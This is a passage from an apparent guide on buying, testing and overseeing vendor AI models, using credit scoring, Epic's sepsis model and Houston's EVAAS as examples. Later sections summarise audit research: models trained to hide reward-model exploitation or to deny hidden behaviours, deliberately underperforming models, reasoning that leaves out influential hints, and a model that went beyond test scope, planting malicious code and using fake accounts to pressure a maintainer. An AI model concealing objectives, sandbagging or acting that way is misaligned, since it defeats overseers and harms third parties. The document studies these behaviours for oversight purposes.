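A purpose such as "helping with lending decisions" is too vague to test. A lender might instead write that the system's score will rank applicants for unsecured loans of up to 10,000, that officers will see it before they decide, and that they will not refuse anyone because of the score alone. The lender should also state how many wrong refusals it will tolerate and what reasons it must be able to give applicants.

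Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) expects much the same of banks and insurers. Under its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, a model's owner has to define the model's purpose and consider how much explainability it requires.

A global explanation helps most at this point. If it shows that the score depends on something the lender doesn't collect, or that asking for a larger loan raises the score, the lender can drop the product before spending anything on tests. The vendor may refuse to reveal the exact weights, but it has much less reason to hide which inputs the model uses and whether each one raises or lowers the score.

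In the EU, the choice of purpose also affects who is legally responsible. If the lender buys a model that predicts which customers will answer an advertisement and uses it to decide who gets credit, the lender becomes the provider under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page. It also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

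The original seller must then supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give the new provider access for testing, unless it clearly specified in advance that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. But a lender that uses a credit score exactly as the vendor intended has no equivalent right to this information and access. Rebranding the score to obtain them would not be worthwhile, because the lender would take on all the provider's other duties and the vendor could still protect its trade secrets.

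### Requesting evidence

The AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk and divides the duties for such systems as follows:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, risks and limits |
| 14 | Provider, which may leave some measures to the deployer | Make sure people can understand, override and stop the system |
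| 25 | Sellers whose customers become providers, and providers and their suppliers | Share information and technical access, or agree in writing what to share |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and keep logs |
| 53 | Maker of a general-purpose model | Give documentation to companies that build systems on the model |

The instructions for use are the main thing a purchaser can demand. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must include the accuracy the vendor measured, the circumstances that could lower it, and any known risks to people's rights. But the vendor has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and describe any means of explaining outputs only "where applicable". The instructions must also include relevant information about the training data when appropriate, but the list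 doesn't include the training records themselves, source code or weights.

The vendor and the lender share the duty of oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the vendor must build in oversight measures, identify measures for the lender to carry out, or both. The vendor must also enable loan officers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call the division of responsibility for this bias asymmetric. A vendor might try to meet its share with an on-screen warning, while the lender sets the workloads and targets that make officers accept scores without checking.

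The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the lender's own duties. If the lender controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. The lender must also keep any system logs under its control for at least six months. If the vendor runs the model on its own computers, the lender may have no logs to keep unless the contract provides for them.

If the vendor uses another company's large language model to read bank statements, the rules on the European Commission's *Article 53* page require that company to give information about the model to the vendor, but not directly to the lender. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information, which includes the model's architecture, its number of parameters and the origin of its training data. It does not include test results, which belong in separate documentation that authorities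 can request. The model's maker must still give the vendor a good understanding of the model's limitations, which would be difficult without any test results. Makers of openly licensed models with published weights are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed Articles 13, 14, 25 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

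Some systems may stay exempt from the high-risk rules for much longer. A vendor that lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lender that buys a score in 2029 might therefore have no right to Article 13 instructions. It is unclear how much a credit model can be retrained before its design counts as significantly changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

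For now, a purchaser can't rely on a certificate of conformity with technical standards either. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). That standard covers the provider's quality management, so a vendor could meet it and still have a model that is poorly suited to the lender's applicants.

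The lender should therefore ask for the evidence whether or not the law requires it. Process explanations are the most useful, particularly the dates and sources of the training loans, test results for each group, uses the vendor advises against, and faults that earlier customers reported. Although a vendor has understandable reasons not to hand over other lenders' loan records, it has no good reason to hide how many loans it tested the model on.

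### What bank supervisors expect

Bank supervisors have dealt with secretive vendors for longer than AI regulators have. In April 2026, US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* accepts that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology. It still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, validate the model, and compare its outputs with real results. Where a bank cannot easily evaluate a model's theory, the guidance suggests using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others.

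But these expectations are weak. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also excluded generative and agentic AI. The guidance would therefore apply to the lender's scoring model but not to a language model that reads the bank statements, even though an error by the language model could produce the wrong score.

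Under the 2011 version, banks were expected to obtain test results from vendors and to plan for the loss of a vendor's model, but the new section on vendor products mentions neither. The OCC, another of the agencies, announced the change in *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin that also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models. The agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, so they may still add guidance on generative systems.

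Canada's approach is stricter. During the consultation on E-23, financial institutions asked what to do about vendors that refuse to share enough documentation. OSFI replied that it had made no allowance for unwilling vendors and that each institution must make sure it gets adequate documentation. It also declined to lower its expectations for third-party "black box" models, and its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. If the vendor relies on another company's model, the institution's review should cover that model too.

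The law firm Torys warns in *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025) that many AI vendors may lack the governance, validation and reporting that E-23 calls for. A large bank can use the guideline to bargain, since a vendor that falls short risks losing every regulated customer in Canada. A small lender facing a dominant vendor may just have fewer products to choose from.

### Testing on local data

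Hospitals learned the value of local tests from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, developed the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals used it. The model was a penalised logistic regression, the same broad type as the worked example. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

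Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The AUC was only 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the alert threshold they studied, the results were as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

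The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it caught. It flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that the researchers had not done so. Tuning the threshold would have changed the counts in the table but not the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. A different definition of sepsis could explain part of the gap. Results from one hospital may not hold at others, but that is also a reason to test locally, because Epic's figures did not show how the model would perform on Michigan's patients.

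When Epic revised the model in 2022, it adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a list of the model's inputs and their weights would have given a careful purchaser a reason to worry before running any test. The local test showed how badly the model performed.

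The lender can run a similar test on its past loans:

1. Choose loans made after the vendor's training data ends, so that the model cannot have learned from them.
2. Send the details as they stood on the day of each application, and keep the repayment results from the vendor.
3. Compare the AUC with the vendor's figure, and count the wrong decisions at the cutoff the lender plans to use.
4. Repeat the counts for each group of applicants.
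5. Change the main stated reason in a sample of cases and check that the score responds.

The test needs enough defaults to give a clear result. If 50 loans out of 1,000 went bad, a measured AUC of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.67 to 0.83. With 500 defaults among 10,000 loans, the interval narrows to about 0.72 to 0.78. A small lender that measures 0.75 after the vendor advertised 0.80 may be unable to tell whether the model really performs worse for its customers. It could pool results with other small lenders, if the vendor's licence allows it.

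Counterfactuals obtained by querying the model directly are the most useful explanations at this stage, and the vendor can allow these queries while keeping the model's internals secret. A vendor that limits the number of queries, insists on choosing the test cases, or forbids customers to disclose the results is restricting the test, and the lender should give that vendor's figures less weight.

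### Writing the contract

A school district in Houston bought scores that it could not check and then had to defend them in court. From 2011, it judged teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system that it licensed from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the method. SAS compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the state average, and calculated an index:

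index = EVAAS score / standard error of the score

An index below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five ratings. For example, an EVAAS score of −3 divided by its standard error of 1.2 gives an index of −2.5. The standard error reflects how uncertain the score is, so a small shortfall based on a lot of data could produce a worse rating than a larger but less certain one.

Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported that 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them had left over three school years. The district said it never dismissed teachers solely for low scores, but the court found evidence that it had proposed to do so.

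SAS kept its source code secret from the district as well as from the teachers. The district did not verify the scores or pay anyone else to do so. It conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert also failed, despite having much greater access to the code. Even when someone found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct the score. It said it would have to pay to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change other teachers' scores.

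The teachers' union and nine teachers sued in 2014. In May 2017, the court rejected their other claims but let them pursue the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure. The court was concerned with whether teachers could check that SAS had calculated their scores correctly, and it treated whether EVAAS measured good teaching as a separate question. Curmudgucation's *Houston Court Throws Out VAM* (2017) reports that the judge thought the proper remedy was to overturn the policy, rather than to make SAS reveal its trade secrets.

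The two sides settled that October. According to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement from the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. Loewus (2017), in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores*, reports that the district also paid $237,000 in legal fees. The district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016 and had not replaced it.

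The case never went to trial, and the constitutional right at issue binds public bodies, so a private lender would not face the same claim. But the lender could easily make the same mistake of buying a score without buying the means to defend it. The following terms would help:

| Term | What the lender could do | What the vendor could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Submit its own cases, and share the results with auditors and regulators | Source code and weights |
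| Reasons | Get the main reasons for each score, with the comparison group and model version | The full formula |
| Corrections | Have one applicant rescored promptly, at no extra charge | Training records |
| Updates | Try a new version on saved cases before it takes effect | How the vendor retrained the model |
| Logs | Obtain the inputs, scores and explanations for its own applicants | Other customers' logs |
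| Disputes | Call on the vendor to explain a score to a court or regulator | The same details from the public |

Local explanations matter most at this stage because applicants will dispute individual decisions. The lender should also make sure that whoever signs the contract has spoken to the people who will write the refusal letters.

Public purchasers can draw on the EU's voluntary model contractual clauses for buying AI, which procurement specialists revised in March 2025. There is a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version provides for audits and requires the supplier to help the public body explain individual results, including by identifying the key factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different outcome. The supplier therefore has to provide something close to both a feature attribution and a counterfactual. A private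 lender could copy these terms almost unchanged.

US federal rules focus more on keeping the purchaser independent. In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to seek terms that let them monitor performance regularly, move their data and models elsewhere, and learn of new AI features before the vendor adds them. In July 2025, an executive order on language models let vendors show compliance through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. It also directed agencies to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. A medium-sized lender is unlikely to get weights if the US government doesn't usually ask for them.

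### Monitoring the model, and renewing or leaving

Once the model is in use, a vendor's update can make the lender's earlier test results out of date. The lender could save 1,000 past applications and resubmit them after each update. If 40 decisions change, staff can read those 40 files and compare the old reasons with the new ones. Running the same set every week would also reveal updates the vendor didn't mention, because an unchanged scoring model should give the same scores. The lender can see how an update affects these cases even if the vendor doesn't want to describe what it altered.

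Financial institutions asked OSFI for a grace period to validate vendors' updates after deploying them. OSFI did not grant one, though an institution may allow limited uses of a model before validation is complete. The AI Act will require a deployer to stop using a system, and to inform the vendor and the authorities without undue delay, if it has reason to think that following the instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender that cannot operate without the score will find it very hard to stop, so it needs a fallback, such as a simple scorecard or extra loan officers.

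Before renewing, the lender should repeat its original comparison of the product with real repayments and with at least one alternative, preferably a readable model. By then it will know much more about the product and can ask, for instance, why the main reasons changed after an update or why officers override the score so often for self-employed applicants. Renewal is also its next good chance to demand the evidence the vendor withheld the first time.

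The lender should also prepare for the end of the contract. Under E-23, institutions should keep a retired model and its documents for a set period as a benchmark or fallback, but the lender cannot keep a model that runs only on the vendor's computers. It could pay the vendor to keep a frozen version available for a year or two. It should also save the inputs, scores and reasons for every past decision, because complaints may arrive after the contract ends. Houston's school district had stopped using EVAAS before the court ruled, but the court held that this did not end the case.

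### Sellers' reasons for secrecy

Vendors usually have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, because a competitor with the model's weights could sell the same score without paying for the data and training. This is a strong argument against publishing the weights, but a much weaker one against showing them to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement. The argument is also weaker for simple models, since a customer may be able to work out the formula from the scores.

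Security is a better reason for withholding details about some products than others. The vendor of a fraud detector may be right to hide details that would help criminals, even from most of the purchaser's staff. A credit model faces fewer deliberate attacks, although a language model that reads bank statements could be vulnerable to documents written to mislead it. The lender needs to know how the vendor tested for such attacks, and the vendor can report this without publishing instructions for carrying them out.

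Vendors also worry that applicants will game the score. Whether this is a problem depends on the input. If applicants learn that debt lowers the score and pay some of it off, they become better risks and the lender gains. If they learn that the model gives higher scores to applications submitted in the morning, they can raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. The argument for secrecy is therefore strongest for the inputs that have the least to do with creditworthiness, which are also the ones a purchaser most needs to know about. The vendor could disclose these inputs to the lender and hide them from applicants, but the lender must give specific reasons for a refusal, which limits how much it can keep from the applicant.

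Three partial remedies are available:

**Independent audit.** An auditor can examine code and training records that the vendor won't show its customers. The lender should ask who paid for the audit, which version it covered and whether the auditor could rerun the model. In Houston, an expert with access to much of the code could not reproduce the scores, so an auditor also needs the data and a working copy of the system. Even a thorough audit may not test the system on applicants like the lender's.

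**Disclosure to a regulator.** The EU's AI Office can order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them, and it can appoint independent auditors. It can do this only for systems it supervises, such as an assistant from the same company that made the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities would normally supervise the lender's specialist vendor, and bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documents through those authorities. Disclosure to a regulator protects trade secrets fairly well and may uncover unlawful systems, but the regulator won't usually pass the documents on to a purchaser deciding whether to buy.

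A lender that can obtain only one of the three should choose test access, because the vendor gives up the least and the lender gets evidence about its own applicants. Researchers at Michigan did not need Epic's training data to show that its sepsis model performed poorly there. Queries have limits, so the lender would still want an audit of a model that decides many large loans.

A lender that gets none of them can instead restrict how it uses the score, which doesn't require the vendor to disclose anything. It might use the score only to decide which applications an officer reads first, and have the officer assess every application without seeing the score. A mistake in the score would then delay an applicant by a few days instead of losing them the loan.

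## Limits when the operator did not train the model

Restricting how officers use a score limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't help the lender find out where the mistake came from. Tracing a mistake gets harder as more companies contribute to each decision. If the vendor uses another company's large language model to read bank statements and fill in the debt ratio, the lender operates a system with at least two developers but deals with only one of them.

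### Reconstructing one refusal

Suppose the refused applicant in the worked example spends 10 per cent of their income on loan repayments and puts another 40 per cent into savings every month. The statement reader counts the savings as repayments and outputs a debt ratio of 50 per cent. The correct figure would have led to approval, as in the earlier case of the mixed-up credit file.

SHAP would correctly show that debt lowered the score, but the debt figure was wrong before the score was calculated, and at least four causes would produce the same error. The base model may have misread the layout of this bank's statements. The vendor may have *fine-tuned* the model (trained it further for this task) on statements in which large monthly transfers were nearly always repayments. The prompt (the instructions the vendor sends with each statement) may include an instruction to count every regular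 payment. The system may also have retrieved an old lending policy that treats regular saving as a financial commitment.

To find the cause, an investigator would need these records:

| Stage | Record needed | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The exact version that read the statement, with its settings and filters | The language model's maker, or the company hosting it |
| Fine-tuning | The training examples and the version they produced | The vendor |
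| Prompt | The full instructions as they stood that day | The vendor |
| Retrieved documents | The passages the system fetched, with their dates | The vendor or the lender, depending on who runs the search |
| Score | The inputs, the version of the formula and the result | The vendor, and the lender if it receives logs |
| Threshold | The cutoff in force and who approved it | The lender |
| Human step | What the officer saw, did and wrote down | The lender |

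Companies often log what they send to an AI service and what they get back, but Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that these logs often omit the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and the thresholds. If a lender needed seven records for each decision, and each record independently had a 90% chance of being kept, it would have all seven for only 48% of its decisions.

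With a complete set, an investigator can rerun the statement and change one stage at a time. If removing the old policy brings the debt ratio back to 10 per cent, the policy was the cause. One rerun isn't enough, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that even the probabilities behind those choices vary between identical requests, because providers process requests in batches and on different machines. The investigator might therefore run each version 20 times and compare how often the error appears.

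The lender can correct this applicant's refusal without any of that work, since an officer only has to compare the debt figure with the statement. But it needs to know the cause to find other applicants with the same problem. If an old policy document caused the error, the lender can review the decisions made since someone added it. If the lender can't tell which stage failed, it may have to recheck every application for which the system read a statement.

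### When an update makes explanations out of date

The language model may also have changed since the refusal. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects a system's behaviour and the provider doesn't disclose it and link it to a named version. The provider might change the weights, a safety filter, a hidden prompt, or the rule that decides which of several models answers a request.

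Abraham and Bucknall examined the public documents and services of nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

| Practice | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Give their models dated or numbered names | 9 |
| Publish safety test results as numbers | 7 |
| Document a fixed version that customers can select | 5 |
| Publish which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
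| Name a fixed, selectable version in their safety evaluation | 1 |
| Let outsiders verify that the model they reach is the one the company evaluated | 0 |

A model's name can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-thinking", but customers select dated versions, and the report doesn't specify which of them produced its results. The same model can also behave differently depending on where a customer buys it. For example, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters that OpenAI's own service doesn't use.

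These findings concern disclosure and don't measure how often models change. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some counts could be off by one or two.

To detect changes in 189 language model services, Chauvin and colleagues sent each one the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. A lasting shift in the average probabilities meant that the service had changed. They found 37 changes. Services hosted by one company, Fireworks, changed 2.2 times a year on average. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about 14 cents a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices.

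A lender could use this method to detect a change, but it wouldn't show whether the provider had retrained the model or just replaced some hardware. It also works only if the service reveals its probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, 23% of the services did.

Suppose the lender assembled its explanation set in March, and an update in June made the statement reader count savings as debt. The scoring formula hasn't changed, so the SHAP values are still faithful, and staff can still confirm by direct query that the stated reason drove the score. But the claim that the score used correct details is now false for people who save regularly. The error rates for each group may be wrong too, if some groups save more than others. Staff who checked only the SHAP values would miss the error.

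*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure of change between two versions of a system:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

Here g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for the same request x. If 40 of the lender's 1,000 saved applications switch between approval and refusal after an update, D is 4%. The paper stresses that a change may be an improvement, so D only identifies the requests that someone should inspect. D also doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same. If the update changed the main reason for refusing another 90 applicants from time in the job to debt, D would still be 4%, but the lender's stored reasons would be wrong for all 90. The lender should therefore count changed reasons separately.

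Saved test cases can also miss a rare new problem, so *RADE* recommends testing fresh cases as well.

An update can also change a model's explanations without affecting its accuracy, much as Pathak's fraud detector stayed accurate while its explanations got worse. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that fine-tuned medical imaging models kept an AUC above 0.99 while the regions highlighted by explanations moved, even on correctly classified images. *ReasonX* (2026) imitated retraining by fitting the same kind of small decision tree to each half of an income dataset. Some of the first tree's counterfactual rules did not fully hold for the second.

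Old explanations can remain useful after a model changes. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) compared an early model's explanations with those of models trained on later data. Changing the five inputs that the old explanation ranked highest moved the new model's score about three quarters as far as changing the new model's own top five. The old explanation had become less precise, but it still identified inputs that mattered. This is reassuring for a credit score that the vendor retrains every year on newer loans, but much less so when a provider replaces one language model with another under the same name, since the two may have little else in common.

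*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers treat each update like a new software component and block it until it passes their own tests. This works if the provider keeps the old version running during testing. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the lender can only discover a problem after it has started to affect applicants.

### What each level of access reveals

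Most of the checks so far require only queries. Wider access would let an investigator learn more about the statement reader:

| Access | What an investigator could learn | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs | Whether the extracted figures match the statements on file | How the reader handles other kinds of statement |
| Queries | Whether changing a name, a layout or a type of transfer changes the figure | Rare failures, and whether the model or a filter caused a result |
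| Queries with probabilities | How close the reader came to giving another figure | Why it preferred the one it gave |
| Weights | Which internal activity affects the figure, and which inputs are most likely to cause errors | Which training examples led to the error |
| Weights and training data | Where the error came from, and whether the test cases were also in the training data | How much harm the error does in the lender's procedure |

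An operator can find faults by querying the model but can't prove that it has none. If 3,000 randomly chosen statements produce no errors, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is no higher than 0.1%. That may be good enough for ordinary mistakes, but not for a fault triggered only by an unusual phrase.

Casper and colleagues explain that an investigator with a model's weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use those calculations to search for inputs that make the model fail instead of guessing which phrases to try. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models by working them out on an open model first. Investigators with the weights can also train the model a little further to see whether it has harmful abilities that ordinary queries don't bring out. Casper and colleagues add that a developer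 could let auditors run such tests on the developer's own servers, without handing over the weights.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on access. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the automated systems that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

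This result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it comes from only one model and four teams. If one team was going to fail for some unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show how they would have done with the weights alone, which is all that most people who download a model get.

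In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the experiment repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

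| Tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| A second AI that writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A second AI that prompts the model to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| A second AI that gives the model raw text to continue | 58.0% |

None of these four tools reads the model's internal activity, yet the three that used a second AI all beat every tool that does read it. This seems to contradict the earlier experiment, but many commercial services accept only ordinary conversation and don't let customers write the start of a reply or submit raw text. A lender with a standard subscription could often use only the method in the first row, while someone who runs the model on their own computers could use all four.

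The results also depended heavily on how the researchers created the hidden behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were the easiest to investigate. For models that learned it from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real faults may be even harder to find, since nobody can be sure that one exists. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might do better.

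Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a study by Taylor and colleagues in which teams with query access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Queries are therefore least reliable when a model behaves differently under investigation.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

The lender could ask the statement reader why it reported a debt ratio of 50 per cent. The reply would probably be clear and plausible, but it would be another output of the same model, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it describes how the model produced that figure.

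Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model uses the text to reach its answer. But other things can affect the answer too, and researchers have tested whether the reasoning mentions them:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that favours a particular option.
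3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. They used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion and an answer key obtained without permission. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is candid.

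Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 newer or similar models with published weights. Over 41,832 runs, hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. It also depended on the hint:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
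|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this option was correct | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this option as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grading system expected this option | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The two least acknowledged hints are the most similar to what a lender's files contain. A branch manager's note calling an applicant a poor risk could influence a model much as the professor's opinion did, without the model mentioning the note in its reasoning.

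These rates are rough. Another way of classifying the same cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Chen and colleagues', probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. Young adds that the company hosting the model may have updated it between the studies, so even researchers can't always be sure which version they tested.

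*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The hint might lead a model to examine one option more closely, and the model might then accurately report the arguments it found. This is a fair criticism of treating the percentages as a complete measure of faithfulness. But an overseer who wants to know whether something improper affected a decision still needs the reasoning to mention it.

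Purchasers often see less of the reasoning than the researchers did, because providers of closed models commonly show customers only a summary of it, or none. Young used a cruder keyword search to compare the reasoning with the final answers, and found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Suppose an improper factor drives 10% of a system's outputs. If the full reasoning mentions the factor in 70% of those cases and never mentions it falsely, the chance that it affected an output falls to about 3% when the reasoning doesn't mention it. If the lender sees only the answers, and they mention the factor in 28.6% of those cases, the chance falls only to about 7%. Reading the reasoning is therefore worthwhile where the provider allows it. A mention of an improper reason deserves investigation, but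 the absence of a mention is much weaker evidence that nothing improper affected the output.

Asking a model what it would do is also unreliable. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted.

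AISI then replayed the situation in a simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real person who was not part of the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar results in other companies' models. It also found that the model's reasoning often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. Anthropic had reported the same pattern in an earlier incident, in which the reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation despite clear evidence that it was the real internet.

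A hacking test is very different from a loan application, and these models are far more capable than a system that reads statements needs to be. But a lender might easily make the same mistake by asking its system whether it takes ethnicity into account and filing the answer as evidence. The lender would learn more by submitting the same statement under different names.

### What open weights change

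A lender that wants more control could insist on a language model with published weights and run it on its own computers. The clearest benefit is that the model stays the same until the lender changes it. The lender can keep the file and compute its *hash*, a short code that changes if anything in the file does. If an applicant complains two years later, the lender can rerun the statement on the same model.

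This advantage mostly disappears if another company hosts the model. Of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected, 34 affected models with published weights, so publishing the weights doesn't guarantee a fixed service. This isn't evidence that hosts change open models more often than closed ones, because most of the services that reveal probabilities run open models. Hosts may also run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, and only one of the seven that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed this for each model. Another, Replicate, identifies every version by a hash, so the other hosts presumably could too.

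A model version that doesn't change keeps its faults as well as its strengths. Nobody else will repair it, and the lender has to decide when a newer model is worth the work of repeating all the tests.

With the weights, the lender can also examine the model's internal activity. The main tools do different things:

- A *probe* is a small model that tries to predict some fact, such as an applicant's ethnic group, from the internal activity.
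- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activity down into many features, some of which people can recognise and name.
- *Steering* adds a chosen pattern to the activity to see how the output changes.

Suppose a probe could predict applicants' ethnic groups from the model's internal activity as it reads their bank statements. This would show that the information is present, perhaps because the model recognises names, but not that it affects the debt ratio. To test that, an investigator could remove the pattern the probe relies on and see whether the ratio changes. A change would be good evidence that the pattern matters, as long as removing other patterns of similar size had less effect.

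A probe that fails is harder to interpret. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could detect a user's politics in a model's internal activity, this would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to them than any set of example conversations. That is right in principle, but in practice the investigator knows only that the probes they tried failed. The model may hold the information in a form those probes can't detect.

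The *AuditBench* results suggest that these tools are best at providing leads. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about governance and criticism of government, and in 15 by giving the models raw text to continue. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating on programming tests. Steering models toward honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because they often reported faults they didn't have.

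Current tools can show that a particular internal pattern affects a particular output, but they can't fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers or rule out hidden faults. They also require skills that few lenders have. A lender with one spare specialist would probably learn more by having that person test the model with well-designed queries than by having them use a sparse autoencoder.

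Published weights usually come without the training data, so the lender still couldn't trace the savings error to the examples behind it. The two OLMo models in Young's study are exceptions, because their developer, the research institute AI2, also publishes the data and code. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo answered 73.3% of the test questions correctly without hints, compared with 90.9% for the best model in the study. Reading bank statements may not require the best model, so access to the data and code could well be worth the lower accuracy.

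### Overseeing by behaviour alone

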